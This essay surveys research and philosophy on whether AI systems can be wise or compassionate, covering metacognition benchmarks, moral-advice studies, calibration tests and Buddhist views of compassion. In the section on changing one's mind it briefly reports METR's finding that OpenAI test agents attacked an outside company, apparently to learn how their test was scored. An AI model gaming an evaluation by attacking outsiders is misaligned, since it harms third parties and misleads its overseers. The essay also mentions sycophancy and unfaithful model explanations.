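Johnson and colleagues think that people need wisdom for what they call intractable problems. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that can't be compared or outcomes that can't be foreseen. Small differences at the start may have enormous effects later, or the pattern someone relies on may be changing. The situation may also be unlike anything the person has met. Sometimes there is a best answer, but finding it would take more computation than anyone could do.

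In the paper, "object-level strategies" are the rules of thumb and stories that people use on such problems, along with formal aids such as a doctor's risk score. A wise person also needs strategies for managing these, by finding missing information, choosing between conflicting rules and checking that the result is sensible.

The paper illustrates this with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She shows intellectual humility by recognising that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She then considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes his experience less relevant, decides that nothing does, and accepts his view over her own. Ron, a political consultant, shows a different skill. He imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the defeat, so that he can prevent it.

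Johnson and colleagues call this group of skills perspectival metacognition, which means managing one's own thinking by recognising its limits, seeking other viewpoints and balancing them. They distinguish it from the metacognition used to check a sum. Unlike a sum, a dispute between two relatives whose complaints are incompatible but partly justified may have no right answer. The paper's main claim about machines is that perspectival metacognition is "the current weak link for wise AI".

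The supporting evidence is mixed. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step was in the right direction. But they often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Most of these failures concern questions with right answers, so they are failures of ordinary metacognition. A system that can't tell when it is guessing about the date of an event would probably also have trouble telling when it is guessing about a marriage, but these findings are not a direct test of that.

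Johnson and colleagues expect wiser machines to be more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. For safety, they would rather align machines with good ways of reasoning, such as leaning towards inaction when some reasonable moral view forbids an act, than with human values, which is a common aim in AI research. People disagree about values, and today's may turn out to be mistaken, as many past values were. Johnson and colleagues would let values continue to develop through institutions.

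A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Johnson and colleagues, points out that metacognition keeps a machine from doing what is wrong from its own perspective but does not address machines with the wrong goals. Bostrom's sand-counting AI, for example, could consult every relevant viewpoint about where the sand is and still have the wrong goal. The paper offers a partial answer: people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But it attributes this tendency to the fact that caring about others often benefits people who will meet again or have reputations to protect. A machine with neither reason might develop wise metacognition without caring about others.

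### Training for wisdom and testing for it

Since developers usually reward a model for its outputs, it may learn to copy a wise person's decisions without the skills behind them. Johnson and colleagues suggest training the model in two steps, first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for (when to be humble, for example) and then to carry it out. Alternatively, developers could require the model to state its strategy along with its answer and reward it only when both are right, which would catch some answers that were right by luck. But the stated strategy is also an output, and the paper cites evidence that models' explanations often don't reflect their actual reasoning.

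More training may not be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk." In that case, the paper suggests changing the system's design. A model could pause whenever its confidence fell below a tested threshold, then think again or look for outside confirmation. It could also keep a record of how reliable each source had been, or submit its conclusions to a debate with separately trained models. There are already working methods similar to some of these proposals, but none has produced a machine that its makers could show to be wise.

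To test a model for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would begin with the tasks that psychologists use for people. They would have to write new, detailed versions, since models have probably seen the published ones. Human raters would score the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and other models could do some of the scoring if their ratings matched the humans'. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, give some reason to think they might. They had GPT-4 and other models look for intellectual humility, perspective-taking and the search for a compromise in stories that 347 Canadian and American adults told about conflicts at work. The models classified the stories robustly compared with expert coders. However, recognising humility in a story is easier than being humble, and a model used as a judge may give higher scores to phrases it would have used itself.

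The proposed tests would also include decisions that an AI might itself face, such as whether to carry out a morally questionable request. Models would then have to reason about their own problems rather than other people's, which is the harder condition in Solomon's paradox. In April 2026, Sam Johnson was still saying that wisdom is a skill AI lacks, in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*.

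### What judges think of models' advice

Most of the direct evidence about models comes from people who read their advice, and it is favourable. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* describes a study with 50 questions from ten advice columns. The 404 participants saw a columnist's answer and one from GPT-4, and rated GPT-4's as more balanced, comprehensive, empathetic and helpful. The comparison was not quite even, because columnists have limited space and also have to entertain readers who don't share the problem.

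Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, The Ethicist, which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. The researchers call this *perceived* moral expertise. The ratings may not show which advice was better, since people who need an ethicist's help may not be able to judge moral arguments reliably.

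Another study, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, partly addresses this concern because one of its three groups of raters consisted of experts. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, described them as probably "the gold standard of people who think about ethical problems all the time". The raters did not know who had written the advice, and all three groups rated it highly. Those who saw both human and AI answers could not tell them apart. This is good evidence of wise output, at least on the kind of written questions that newspapers print.

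The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Scientific American, thinks that models reason about morality far better than the average person, partly because they have learned from more books and social situations than anyone could. The same magazine published an essay titled *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, which recommends first considering what makes advice good. Hagendorff's reason is more convincing when the adviser's difficulty is not having heard of enough cases than when it is finding out what is particular to the case at hand.

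Language models do well on tests with an answer key, as they do in the ratings. Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared five chatbots with 276 applicants on 12 difficult social situations, using the judgements of 109 experts as the standard. The chatbots did well, as the title of PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* indicates. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81 per cent correct on five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The human average was 56 per cent, but it came from earlier studies. In both studies, the models chose answers based on descriptions that someone else had already reduced to the relevant facts.

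### Agreeing with people, and seeing as they do

A model's moral judgments can be close to people's overall and still differ in many individual cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* describes how GPT-4o and an older model were compared with 940 people who had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people did. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Part of that gap arises because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere between two whole numbers. Even so, a model that gives many different acts the same score is missing distinctions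 that matter in a family quarrel.

*CLASH* (2025) is closer to what Johnson and colleagues mean by perspective. In this test, a model must judge whether a character with particular values would find an action in a high-stakes dilemma acceptable, and sometimes how the answer changes when the character's outlook changes. In about 85 per cent of a sample of wrong answers, the model had confused the values involved. Some models reasoned correctly that waiting in an emergency room went against a character's core value, but then called the case "ambiguous" when the answer was a definite no. Hedging was a mistake here, although it is often a sign of humility and Berlin raters reward it. Smaller models made such mistakes more often.

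Hedging sounds better than it is when the dilemma is familiar. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as learned, cautious and eager to please. They recognised the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), named the relevant philosophies and noted that reasonable people disagree. The paper warns that models may answer famous cases with well-rehearsed summaries, without having to form a judgement from unfamiliar facts. This is a reason to give more weight to *CLASH* than to another essay on the trolley problem.

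### Rational is not the same as wise

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader test, covering psychology, reasoning, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. The better models outperformed people at scientific reasoning and on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. They also showed fewer of the usual decision-making biases, though some were still prone to the illusion of control and to overlooking their own biases. People did better at basic logical reasoning.

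Parts of the benchmark are hard to interpret as evidence about a machine. The researchers gave models questionnaires on self-reflection and on managing emotions, and the models outscored people on self-reflection and on reinterpreting an emotional situation. All the models also rated their own rationality higher than people rate theirs. A person answering such questions is describing their own life, but a model's answers mostly show which self-description it tends to produce. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the questionnaires.

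The games show most clearly why a high rationality score need not be a sign of wisdom. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Zhou and colleagues counted betrayal as the rational choice because game theory predicts it. In a game about paying into a common fund, they also counted keeping one's money as rational. By this standard most models were less rational than people, and only one, an older Google model, did better overall (0.78 against 0.72). A generous player would lose points in these games, although other parts of the benchmark reward groups that cooperate.

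Newer results qualify the finding that games are too hard for models. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models often beat people at games that require thinking about what others think. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports large differences between ten leading models. A player who divides a sum has a selfish reason to offer more if the partner can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Only five of the models offered more in that case. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people, but the offers don't show whether this reflects concern for the partner or a habit of sounding fair.

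### Knowing when one is wrong in 2026

Perhaps the most basic part of Socrates' wisdom was that he could tell what he knew from what he didn't. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested something close to this in 38 models, using 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Every problem came in two versions, one of which included a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't. The problems were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers.

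Without the extra passage, the models answered 58.7 per cent of the problems correctly. Adding it lowered their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that work through problems step by step were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much. When the models were wrong, they still gave full explanations and their conclusions still followed from their reasoning, but the reasoning itself had gone wrong. A reader who judged the answers by how sensible they sounded would have missed most of the errors. This is worrying because so much of the evidence for models' wisdom comes from readers' judgments.

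Akimitsu separately asked the models to rate how difficult each problem was. They could pick out the hardest ones, but otherwise their ratings barely predicted whether they would succeed (a correlation of −0.19 with accuracy). The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on problems they had rated as easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves a hard problem can't do worse on it. The models also rated the versions with the misleading passage as slightly easier, though that difference could be due to chance. A difficulty rating is not quite the same as confidence in a particular answer, so this is an indirect test of calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy.

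*ESI-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that have to explore a scene and answer questions about it. People tended to look for a view that might prove them wrong, and changed their minds when they found one. Models often stopped early with high confidence. The researchers based this comparison on a close look at representative cases and only sketch how to measure it.

So the weaknesses that Johnson and colleagues described in 2025 have not disappeared, at least on questions with a right answer. Akimitsu's study includes some models from 2025, and he left two out because of their cost, so the best systems of 2026 may do better. It is less clear whether current models still have trouble with other people's perspectives. Developers have since replaced the models tested in *CLASH*, and a newer model could be much better at keeping track of a character's values but still fail to notice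 that it had misunderstood the character.

### Changing one's mind for the right reasons

In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Only weeks earlier, the evaluation organisation METR had reported on OpenAI test agents that attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how their test was scored. The two events illustrate that AI can be highly capable and still have poor judgement, but they don't prove that this has to be the case.

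In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a way to measure that separation. He defines artificial wisdom by behaviour, as reliably regulating decisions in light of their context, and makes no claim about consciousness. In the test, a model gives advice on a case that changes in stages. Beforehand, a panel of two specialists, two representatives of the people affected and two ethical or institutional reviewers decides which responses would be acceptable at each stage and which changes ought to make the model reconsider. A second team then looks for flaws in the panel's rules.

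The woman who wants the letter might mention halfway through the conversation that her brother began treatment for a gambling addiction last month. That should make a model reconsider, even if it ends up giving the same advice. If she only repeats, more angrily, that she wants the letter tonight, the facts about her brother haven't changed. A sycophantic model might give in to her anger, and a stubborn one might ignore the treatment. Most single-question tests would not distinguish either model from a wise adviser.

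Piran's raters score each response from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. In his example, a model recommends releasing some corrected data because an audit has resolved the only known risk. The answer gets a 4 for its use of evidence if it adds that a new finding would reopen the question, and a 3 if it doesn't. Raters give no credit for lists of affected people or cautious phrases unless these influence the decision. Each response also gets two pass/fail scores, one for whether the action is acceptable and one for whether the action, the stated uncertainty and the justification are all acceptable. A response with an unacceptable action fails both, however eloquent its justification.

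Two further scores cover what happens between stages, one for responding properly to changes that matter and the other for holding steady when a change doesn't. A model gets credit for holding steady only if its previous answer was adequate, so it can't earn marks by repeating a mistake. Piran also doesn't count later events against a decision that was reasonable when the model made it. Whitcomb made the same allowance for wise people whose choices end in tragedy through bad luck.

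The proposal reports all nine scores side by side, with the lowest as a secondary summary, because an average could hide a serious failing. Where reasonable people disagree about a case, the panel writes more than one standard and scores the model against each. This is more honest than pretending there is a single wise answer, but a model can then look wise by one standard and not by another.

The method is still mainly a design. Piran has run simulations to work out how many cases and models a real trial would need, and a small study of 71 records using an earlier scoring scheme. He leaves open whether the scores would predict good decisions better than existing capability tests do. The planned cases also involve only advice that nobody carries out, so passing would show that a model can keep its judgement under pressure in conversation, but not whether it would do so when taking actions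 itself.

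## Can something that may not feel be compassionate?

A model that passed Piran's test would have kept its judgement under pressure, but it might not care about the person it was advising. Goetz and colleagues' definition rules out compassion without feeling, but other psychologists treat compassion as a combination of abilities and motives, some of which do not obviously involve feeling. Researchers have begun to look for emotion-related states inside models, but nobody knows whether a model feels anything. Even if models feel nothing, they might still have some components of compassion.

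### The parts of compassion

Psychologists have tended to use "compassion", "empathy", "kindness" and "pity" interchangeably, which has held back research, according to *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion*. In 2016 the psychologist Clara Strauss and her colleagues reviewed definitions of compassion and combined them into one with five parts. By their definition, a compassionate person recognises suffering, understands that all human beings suffer, feels moved by the person suffering, tolerates any discomfort this causes, and acts or wants to act to relieve the suffering.

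Recognising suffering seems possible without feeling. If the woman with the letter types that she hasn't slept since her brother shouted at her, a model can tell that she is distressed. It will miss what she doesn't put into words, but so would a friend reading the same message.

Understanding that everyone suffers is partly knowing a fact, which a model can state and apply. In people, this understanding often includes the thought that they could be in the sufferer's place, which makes it harder to look down on that person. That thought would be false for a machine that could not suffer, though the machine might treat the person as an equal for other reasons.

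Being moved is the part of compassion that most plainly requires feeling. On a weaker reading, though, her distress moves a system if it changes what the system tries to do, for example by making it stop polishing the letter and ask whether she is safe. Only something that can be uncomfortable can tolerate discomfort. But tolerance matters because it keeps the helper from turning away, and a machine can turn away without any discomfort. A model does so if it answers every mention of violence with a helpline number and a change of subject, which leaves her as alone as if a friend had been too embarrassed to talk about it.

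A model can also act, if only by writing. But an action needs the right motive to count as compassion; a fire sprinkler relieves suffering without being compassionate. The psychologist Paul Gilbert treats compassion as a basic motive. *Assessing compassionate abilities* describes his account, in which signs of distress or need trigger a suitable response. He distinguishes the ability to notice and engage with suffering from the ability to do something useful about it, and *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* mentions recent evidence that the two may depend on partly different systems in the body.

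A machine could fit this description more easily than it could fit a definition based on feeling, but the sprinkler nearly fits it as well. An animal's motives compete with one another, as when a mother leaves her food because her infant is crying. Something similar might distinguish a model from a sprinkler. If a model regularly gave up something else that training had led it to pursue, such as the user's approval, to relieve someone's suffering, it would be reasonable to say that it had a motive in Gilbert's sense, or at least something that served the same function. Whether that would be enough for compassion depends on whether having a motive without feeling can count as being moved.

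### The argument that empathic AI is impossible

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". The paper is about doctors and nurses, and it allows that machines might reproduce states related to empathy, such as compassion and sympathy. Its argument therefore counts against machine compassion only if compassion depends on empathy in the paper's sense.

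They use "clinical empathy" to mean imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, with one's own emotions as a guide. They cite research on why it matters. A patient may say anxiously that her headache kept coming back, then wait to see whether the doctor responds to the anxiety before revealing more. Patients do not fully follow about half of all medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends a good deal on whether the doctor seems worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who sense empathy when they hear their diagnosis also cope better afterwards.

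Montemayor and colleagues think a machine could only infer what another person feels, by observing outward signs and applying a rule. They appeal to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people do not discover their own sadness by noticing that their head is hanging. Since people don't match their own feelings to outward signs, they don't use such a match to understand others either. On this view, people instead resonate with the other person's emotion, which guides their imagination.

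This is a plausible description of a good nurse, but the contrast with machines is less clear. Wittgenstein rejected the argument by analogy, which infers other people's feelings from one's own inner states. A language model need not reason this way. It has learned from a vast amount of text what frightened people say, what they leave out and what tends to comfort them, though this may not be empathy.

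The other half of their case concerns attention. A doctor notices what matters because she wants to help her patient. Montemayor and colleagues hold that a machine has no such wish, so it picks out the right thing only by accident, and anyone who relies on it is relying on luck. "Accident" seems the wrong word for a system that is reliably right. A pacemaker doesn't care about its owner, but the owner isn't relying on luck. The objection is stronger when the usual methods fail. If the standard reassurance is making a patient worse, a doctor who wants him to get better has a reason to notice, while a system that learned to produce reassurance may keep producing it.

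Montemayor and colleagues base their argument on motivation rather than consciousness. They say that a patient must have certain experiences to benefit from empathy, but that the person giving it need not be in any special conscious state, because her attention is on the patient. Even a conscious machine, they add, would lack empathy if it lacked the social and emotional motivation that directs human attention. Their argument therefore doesn't assume that machines are unconscious, but they do have to show that no machine could have the right motivation. Their main reason is that human empathy grows out of biological emotions. But, as with bodies and wisdom, the fact that people acquired empathy in one way doesn't show that there is no other way to acquire it.

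Montemayor and colleagues' moral argument is easier to accept. A person with dementia may believe that a machine's concern is real, and comforting her through that belief deceives her. Patients who know they are talking to a machine face a different risk. Hospitals are short of money, and if they call a program "empathic", people may gradually stop expecting empathy from the staff. Montemayor and colleagues do not object to software that works like a clever diary and helps people reflect on their emotions, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

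The objections in *Why care resists coding* also depend on what the machine is doing. The paper distinguishes AI that assists a clinician, who remains answerable for the patient, from AI that takes over part of the contact with patients. It objects mainly to the second use, because it regards care as a relationship in which both people are vulnerable. For example, nurses stay with patients who frighten, disappoint or bore them.

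### Attention that costs something

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that receiving empathy shows someone that she matters to the giver, because empathy takes effort and people choose whom to give it to. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) gave an early version of this argument, and *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, set it out more fully. People have limited time and emotional energy, and empathising is tiring, so they often avoid it when they can and usually keep it for people close to them. A chatbot makes no such effort and would respond just as warmly to anyone else, so its kind words are not evidence that the recipient matters to it.

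Suppose a friend sits up with the woman until two in the morning although he has to be at work at seven. She learns that he will probably come again next month if she needs him. A chatbot may say kinder and more sensible things than he does, but it would be equally kind to her brother if he wrote to it a minute later. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry proposes that this is why people value a message less if they believe AI edited it. Real empathy changes what they expect of the relationship much more than low-effort or automated empathy does.

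Rubin and colleagues also say that AI, at least in its current form, lacks motivational empathy, meaning concern for someone and readiness to help. According to a later report in Nautilus, Perry says that chatbots can express cognitive and motivational empathy but can't share anyone's joy or pain. These positions are compatible if expressing concern is different from having it, but readers could easily take "can express" to mean that chatbots have that concern.

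Perry's argument explains well why people want empathy from other people, but it is less convincing as an account of what compassion is. A gift from a poor person may be stronger evidence of friendship than the same gift from a millionaire, but it doesn't feed anyone better. Compassion aims at relieving suffering, and a doctor who cares equally about all her patients is not less compassionate because none of them can feel special. Many Buddhists would say she is more compassionate. If a bodhisattva cared for all beings without limit or favourites, the woman couldn't infer from their attention that she was uniquely important to them either.

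### In praise of empathic AI

Some psychologists and philosophers think that what a machine feels matters less than what its words do for people. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside whether AI can have empathy. Its four authors, who include the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and the psychologist Paul Bloom, had disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agree that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling understood and cared about, and that AI could make this more common.

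They point out that people are often bad at empathy. People avoid empathising with strangers, tire of it, and give more of it to their own ethnic or religious group. They may also treat others unfairly to favour the person they feel for. ChatGPT did not seem to have these faults when the authors talked with it. When they invited it to favour someone unfairly, it cited norms of fairness. This was an informal test by people trying out a new tool, and it gives little evidence of how a chatbot would behave over months with one lonely user.

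Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge the risks, and they think it is dishonest to conceal that a machine is producing the words. People used to sympathy that never runs out may become impatient with friends who have their own troubles, and people who let a machine express concern on their behalf may lose the ability to do it themselves. Unconditional empathy can also encourage bad conduct. A chatbot that sympathised with everyone might comfort the brother about his sister's meanness and then help him word his next request for money.

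Molly Crockett objects to the thinking behind such comparisons. *Compassion at the Frontier* (Scammell, 2025) reports her argument that people who say chatbots can replace therapists degrade human empathy, because they treat compassion as "hard work we'd rather avoid". Someone who sits with a dying parent may find it exhausting and still not want a machine to do it for them. Inzlicht and colleagues could agree, since they do not recommend replacing people, but they list tiredness among the faults that AI lacks, whereas Perry holds that people's attention is valuable partly because they tire.

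Another reply to the sceptics, made in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, is that requiring a machine to feel is a stricter standard than health care normally applies. Clinicians usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI could plausibly meet this definition. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) is more careful, arguing that the requirements depend on the use. A care assistant mainly has to be helpful, but patients in therapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness may need to feel that someone is truly concerned for them, and some researchers think the concern must be genuine.

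In his earlier book *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them, because it favours people who are near, attractive or similar to oneself and makes one victim seem more important than a thousand. He recommends compassion instead, meaning caring about people and wanting them to do well, without necessarily sharing their pain. A parent can comfort a child who is afraid of thunder without being afraid. *An empirical examination of the factor structure of compassion* mentions a finding that fits this distinction, which is that training in empathy and training in compassion activate different brain regions.

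If Bloom is right, a machine's inability to share anyone's pain does not by itself rule out compassion. But the parent still cares about the child, and probably feels tenderness while she holds him. Showing that compassion requires no feeling at all would take a further argument.

### Intention

Many Buddhists would judge whether an act is compassionate by the intention behind it. In the Pali scriptures, the Buddha says that by karma he means intention (cetanā). If two people each give a beggar a coin, one out of kindness and the other to impress a neighbour, their acts differ morally. By the same reasoning, a letter that spares the brother's feelings is not in itself an act of compassion by the model, because the same words could be written with or without a compassionate intention.

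Vasubandhu's list of the factors present in every moment of mind includes both feeling and intention (cetanā), as the Theravāda list does, so anything with intentions also has some feeling. A system that felt nothing would have no intentions, and its help would have no more moral quality of its own than rain at the end of a drought. But "feeling" in these lists means experiencing something as pleasant, painful or neither, which is much less than an emotion. A mind whose experiences were all neutral would meet the condition. So on this analysis a machine would need experiences to have intentions, but not emotions such as grief or tenderness.

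A machine without intentions of its own can still carry out other people's. Suppose one company builds a comforting chatbot because its founders want to relieve loneliness, and another builds an identical one to keep subscribers from leaving. A user would get the same replies from both. A Buddhist could say that the first company acted with compassion and the second with greed, but those judgements would describe the companies, not the chatbots.

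Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan monk who directs the science centre at Gaden Jangtse Monastery, thinks compassion requires more than a bare intention. ("Geshe" is the title of a monk or nun with an advanced degree in Buddhist philosophy.) In an interview for the Civic AI Network (2026), he said AI might appear very compassionate, since it could have all the information about how compassionate people behave. But he thinks compassion in the full sense has to come from felt experience. The care people have received leaves traces in their minds that affect how they treat others. He said intention in Buddhism is a deep care that people cultivate, rather than an algorithm or a calculation.

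Geshe Lodoe Sangpo gives the example of a friend, also a monk, who saw children living in a slum and founded a school for them. The local schools had not worked for these children, and neighbours resisted, but the monk kept going for years, and the school now supports 700 children. Knowing about their situation would not have been enough, since other people knew about it too. Geshe Lodoe Sangpo concludes that compassion is "a way of being" rather than a skill.

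He also makes a claim about conduct that doesn't depend on feeling. Real compassion can look unpleasant, because a person thinking of someone's long-term good may have to be firm. He suspects that AI would always be soothing and would relieve only immediate distress. This describes sycophancy well, and researchers could test a particular model for it. A model that told the woman something she didn't want to hear and turned out to be right would be a counterexample to his suspicion, but not to his view that compassion has to be felt. He says he knows little about AI, and he became more hopeful about it after hearing about small systems that would help communities build relationships.

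### The Mind and Life Dialogue

Geshe Lodoe Sangpo had also spoken at the thirty-ninth Mind and Life Dialogue, a meeting on minds, AI and ethics held in October 2025. Varela helped to start this series of meetings between scientists and the Dalai Lama. According to the Dalai Lama's website (*Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX*, 2025), Geshe Lodoe Sangpo said that AI cannot love but can help people love better. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher warned against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. He said that when a chatbot writes that it feels compassion for someone, these are just words.

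Thupten Jinpa, who translates for the Dalai Lama and chairs the Mind and Life Institute's board, gave a stronger warning. Scammell reports him saying that people should "never cross the line of attributing sentience to a machine". Jinpa argued that using words such as "sentient" for machines undermines the special place of human sentience, which makes it easier for people to dehumanise one another, and that dehumanisation has led to horrors before.

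This argument is about the effects of a way of speaking, so it doesn't show that machines lack sentience. It could also work against Jinpa's purpose. People have often excused cruelty by denying that their victims felt much, and if a machine did suffer, a rule against ever saying so would repeat that mistake. A more defensible rule would require strong evidence of suffering. A chatbot's own statement is not strong evidence, because it learned to write from people who do feel things. Jinpa proposed compassion as a guiding principle for AI developers and a standard for judging what they make. A system can meet that standard by treating vulnerable people well, whether or not it feels anything for them.

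The linguist Emily Bender thinks the confusion starts with the term "artificial intelligence". In her talk she argued that it doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that "automation" would make it easier to ask who is building what, and why. In *Reflecting on "AI" in the Himalayan foothills* (2025), she recalls that some speakers used the term for chatbots, some for imaginary future minds, and others for an unspecified range of technologies. At the end of the first session, a monk or nun in the audience asked what AI was. When Crockett asked Bender's panel to name a word they would like people to stop using, Bender chose "artificial intelligence" and challenged the audience to rephrase their sentences without it for a few days.

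Bender's exercise makes the question more definite. "Can AI be compassionate?" has no single answer if "AI" covers both a program that approves credit card payments and a mind that nobody has built, so it is clearer to ask whether a program that learned to predict text can be moved by someone's suffering. Her preferred word, "automation", also draws attention to the people whose intentions lie behind the machine, as the Buddhist analysis of the two companies does. But calling a system automation doesn't show that it has no intentions of its own, which would need an argument about the system itself.

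### A machine with nothing to let go of

Krašovec (2025), in *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium*, draws on Mahāyāna texts and contemporary neuroscience and thinks that machines may be better suited to awakening than people. He argues that living things have needs, so their intelligence comes with desire and attachment, which make them suffer. People who want to be free of this have to work with minds that keep producing new desires, including the desire to understand more.

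Krašovec illustrates the difficulty with a Zen story. A master finds a student meditating to become a Buddha, sits down beside him and starts polishing a tile, saying he is making a mirror. When the student objects that polishing will never turn a tile into a mirror, the master asks how meditating will turn the student into a Buddha. Krašovec takes the story to mean that people can't overcome being human while they remain human. A machine that had no desires to begin with might avoid the problem, a possibility he calls "machine Buddhism".

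He concedes, however, that it would leave compassion behind. People seek awakening because they and others suffer, and compassion is a prime motive for the search. A machine with no emotional involvement in the world would lack that motive. The essay mostly favours machines, but this concession is a major one for a Mahāyāna Buddhist, since a bodhisattva's purpose is to free others.

Krašovec assumes that machines don't suffer, and he doesn't argue for this at length. Never having had a desire is also not obviously an achievement, since stones have never had one and they aren't awakened. He accepts something like this point, because he treats having no ego as necessary but not sufficient for machine Buddhism.

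Krašovec's claim about compassion also needs some refinement. It is more plausible as the claim that compassion has to begin in a being that can suffer, even if it continues after the suffering has stopped. People can feel compassion for pains they have never had, as a man can for a woman in labour, but he has had other pains. Buddhists believe that a Buddha no longer suffers and is more compassionate than anyone else, so compassion cannot require that one is suffering now. But a Buddha was once an ordinary being who suffered as others do.

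### Compassion without a reference point

Mahāyāna authors distinguish three kinds of compassion, the highest of which may seem to fit machines much better. One kind is directed at suffering beings, as when Buddhaghosa's meditator thinks of a wretched person. Another is directed at the passing physical and mental events that, on the Buddhist analysis, make up what people call a being. The highest kind has no reference point, because whoever has it no longer thinks in terms of a helper, a person helped and the help given.

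In the ninth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a verse guide to the bodhisattva's path, the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva considers the objection that if no beings ultimately exist, there is no one to have compassion for. He answers that compassion is for beings as people ordinarily think of them, an idea that a bodhisattva accepts for the sake of the goal. In the same chapter he compares a Buddha to the wish-fulfilling jewel of Indian stories, which gives people what they want without deliberating. A Buddha likewise helps without having to plan or make an effort.

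A language model can seem to fit this description. It responds to whoever asks, doesn't tire, has no favourites and may have no self. If the highest compassion needs no self and no deliberation, perhaps a machine already meets conditions that people take lifetimes to meet.

But Śāntideva explains that the jewel-like help depends on people who are ready for it and on the vows the Buddha made earlier, as a bodhisattva. Those vows, and the long practice that followed, involved much deliberate concern for particular beings. Neither a concert pianist nor a mechanical piano thinks about which key to press next, but only the pianist had to learn. A model also goes through long training, but nothing in that training requires it to have wanted anyone to be free of suffering. Tricycle mentions proposals to give AI an ethos based on the bodhisattva vow, but leaves open whether artificial compassion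 is possible.

The Buddhist denial of a permanent self doesn't show that a machine can be compassionate either. Buddhists who hold this view don't deny that people have experiences, whereas a machine might have none. Buddhist commentators have disagreed about how much of an ordinary mind a Buddha keeps. Scholars of the Gelug school, to which Geshe Lodoe Sangpo's monastery belongs, hold that a Buddha is conscious of everything, so for them the jewel illustrates that a Buddha helps without effort, not that a Buddha lacks a mind.

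The jewel also differs from a Buddha because it grants whatever people wish for. The woman wishes for a letter ending all contact with her brother, and a jewel would supply it. A Buddha is supposed to help people out of suffering, which may mean not giving them what they ask for. Buddhistdoor describes a bodhisattva's care as covering both the immediate needs and the long-term well-being of all beings.

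Śāntideva's next comparison suits machines better than the jewel. A healer who can cure poisoning consecrates a pillar and then dies, and the pillar goes on curing people long afterwards. The pillar has no mind, and its power comes from what the healer did. A language model might relieve suffering in this way, by passing on the care of the many people whose letters, advice and consolations it learned from. The compassion would then belong to those people, and to the model's developers so far as they wanted to relieve suffering and not just to make money.

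## Do people find AI responses compassionate, and do they help?

Researchers have mostly measured what people think of language models' replies, and only some have also measured whether people felt better weeks later. Readers usually find the models' replies more compassionate than the human replies shown beside them. There is less evidence that the replies help, and some experiments suggest that people prefer replies that leave them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

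### Doctors, volunteers and chatbots

In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public, and put them to ChatGPT. Healthcare professionals then rated ChatGPT's answers and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which. They judged about 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, against less than 5 per cent of the doctors'. But the doctors were busy people writing quick replies to strangers, and they wrote far less than ChatGPT did. The study fairly represents how doctors answer on the forum, but not how they talk to patients in a consultation.

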